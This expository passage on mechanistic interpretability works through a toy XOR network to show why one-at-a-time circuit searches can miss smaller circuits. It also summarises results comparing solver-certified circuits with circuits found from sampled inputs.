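A set of components that reproduces a behaviour without the rest of the network is a circuit, the internal counterpart of a sufficient reason. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, show what can go wrong in the search for a small one. Their toy network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components:

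| Components | Value |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ |
| v₄ and v₅ | x₁ ⊕ x₂ |
| v₆ | 0 |

The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network combines all six components with ⊕, and everything cancels except x₂. The component v₁ alone reproduces this output, and so do v₂ and v₄ together. The set {v₁, v₂, v₃} also reproduces it, but no longer does if any one member is removed. A search that removes one component at a time would therefore stop there, even though removing v₂ and v₃ together would leave v₁, which is enough.

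The duality between the two forms of explanation fails here too. Removing v₁ from the full network makes the output always 0, so the behaviour is lost, but {v₂, v₄} produces the behaviour without v₁. As with probabilistic reasons, the duality fails because adding components to a set that works can stop it from working.

Hadad and colleagues prove that the duality holds again whenever adding components to a circuit can never break it. A smallest circuit is then a smallest hitting set of the "blocking sets", which are groups of components whose corruption breaks the behaviour, and removing components one at a time gives a subset-minimal circuit. They also show that adding components is safe when, roughly, the circuit is required to match the full network over a whole range of inputs while the other components take any combination of the values they can have over that range or a larger one.

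One study tested circuits in four small image networks, using a solver to check every input in a small region around the chosen images. Circuits that a standard method found from sampled inputs matched the full network throughout the region in only 10% to 47% of cases. Circuits that the solver certified matched it in every case and were only slightly larger, but finding one took 3 to 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for the standard method. Solvers can't yet certify circuits in the largest models, so an overseer of a language model has to rely on circuits tested only on sampled inputs.
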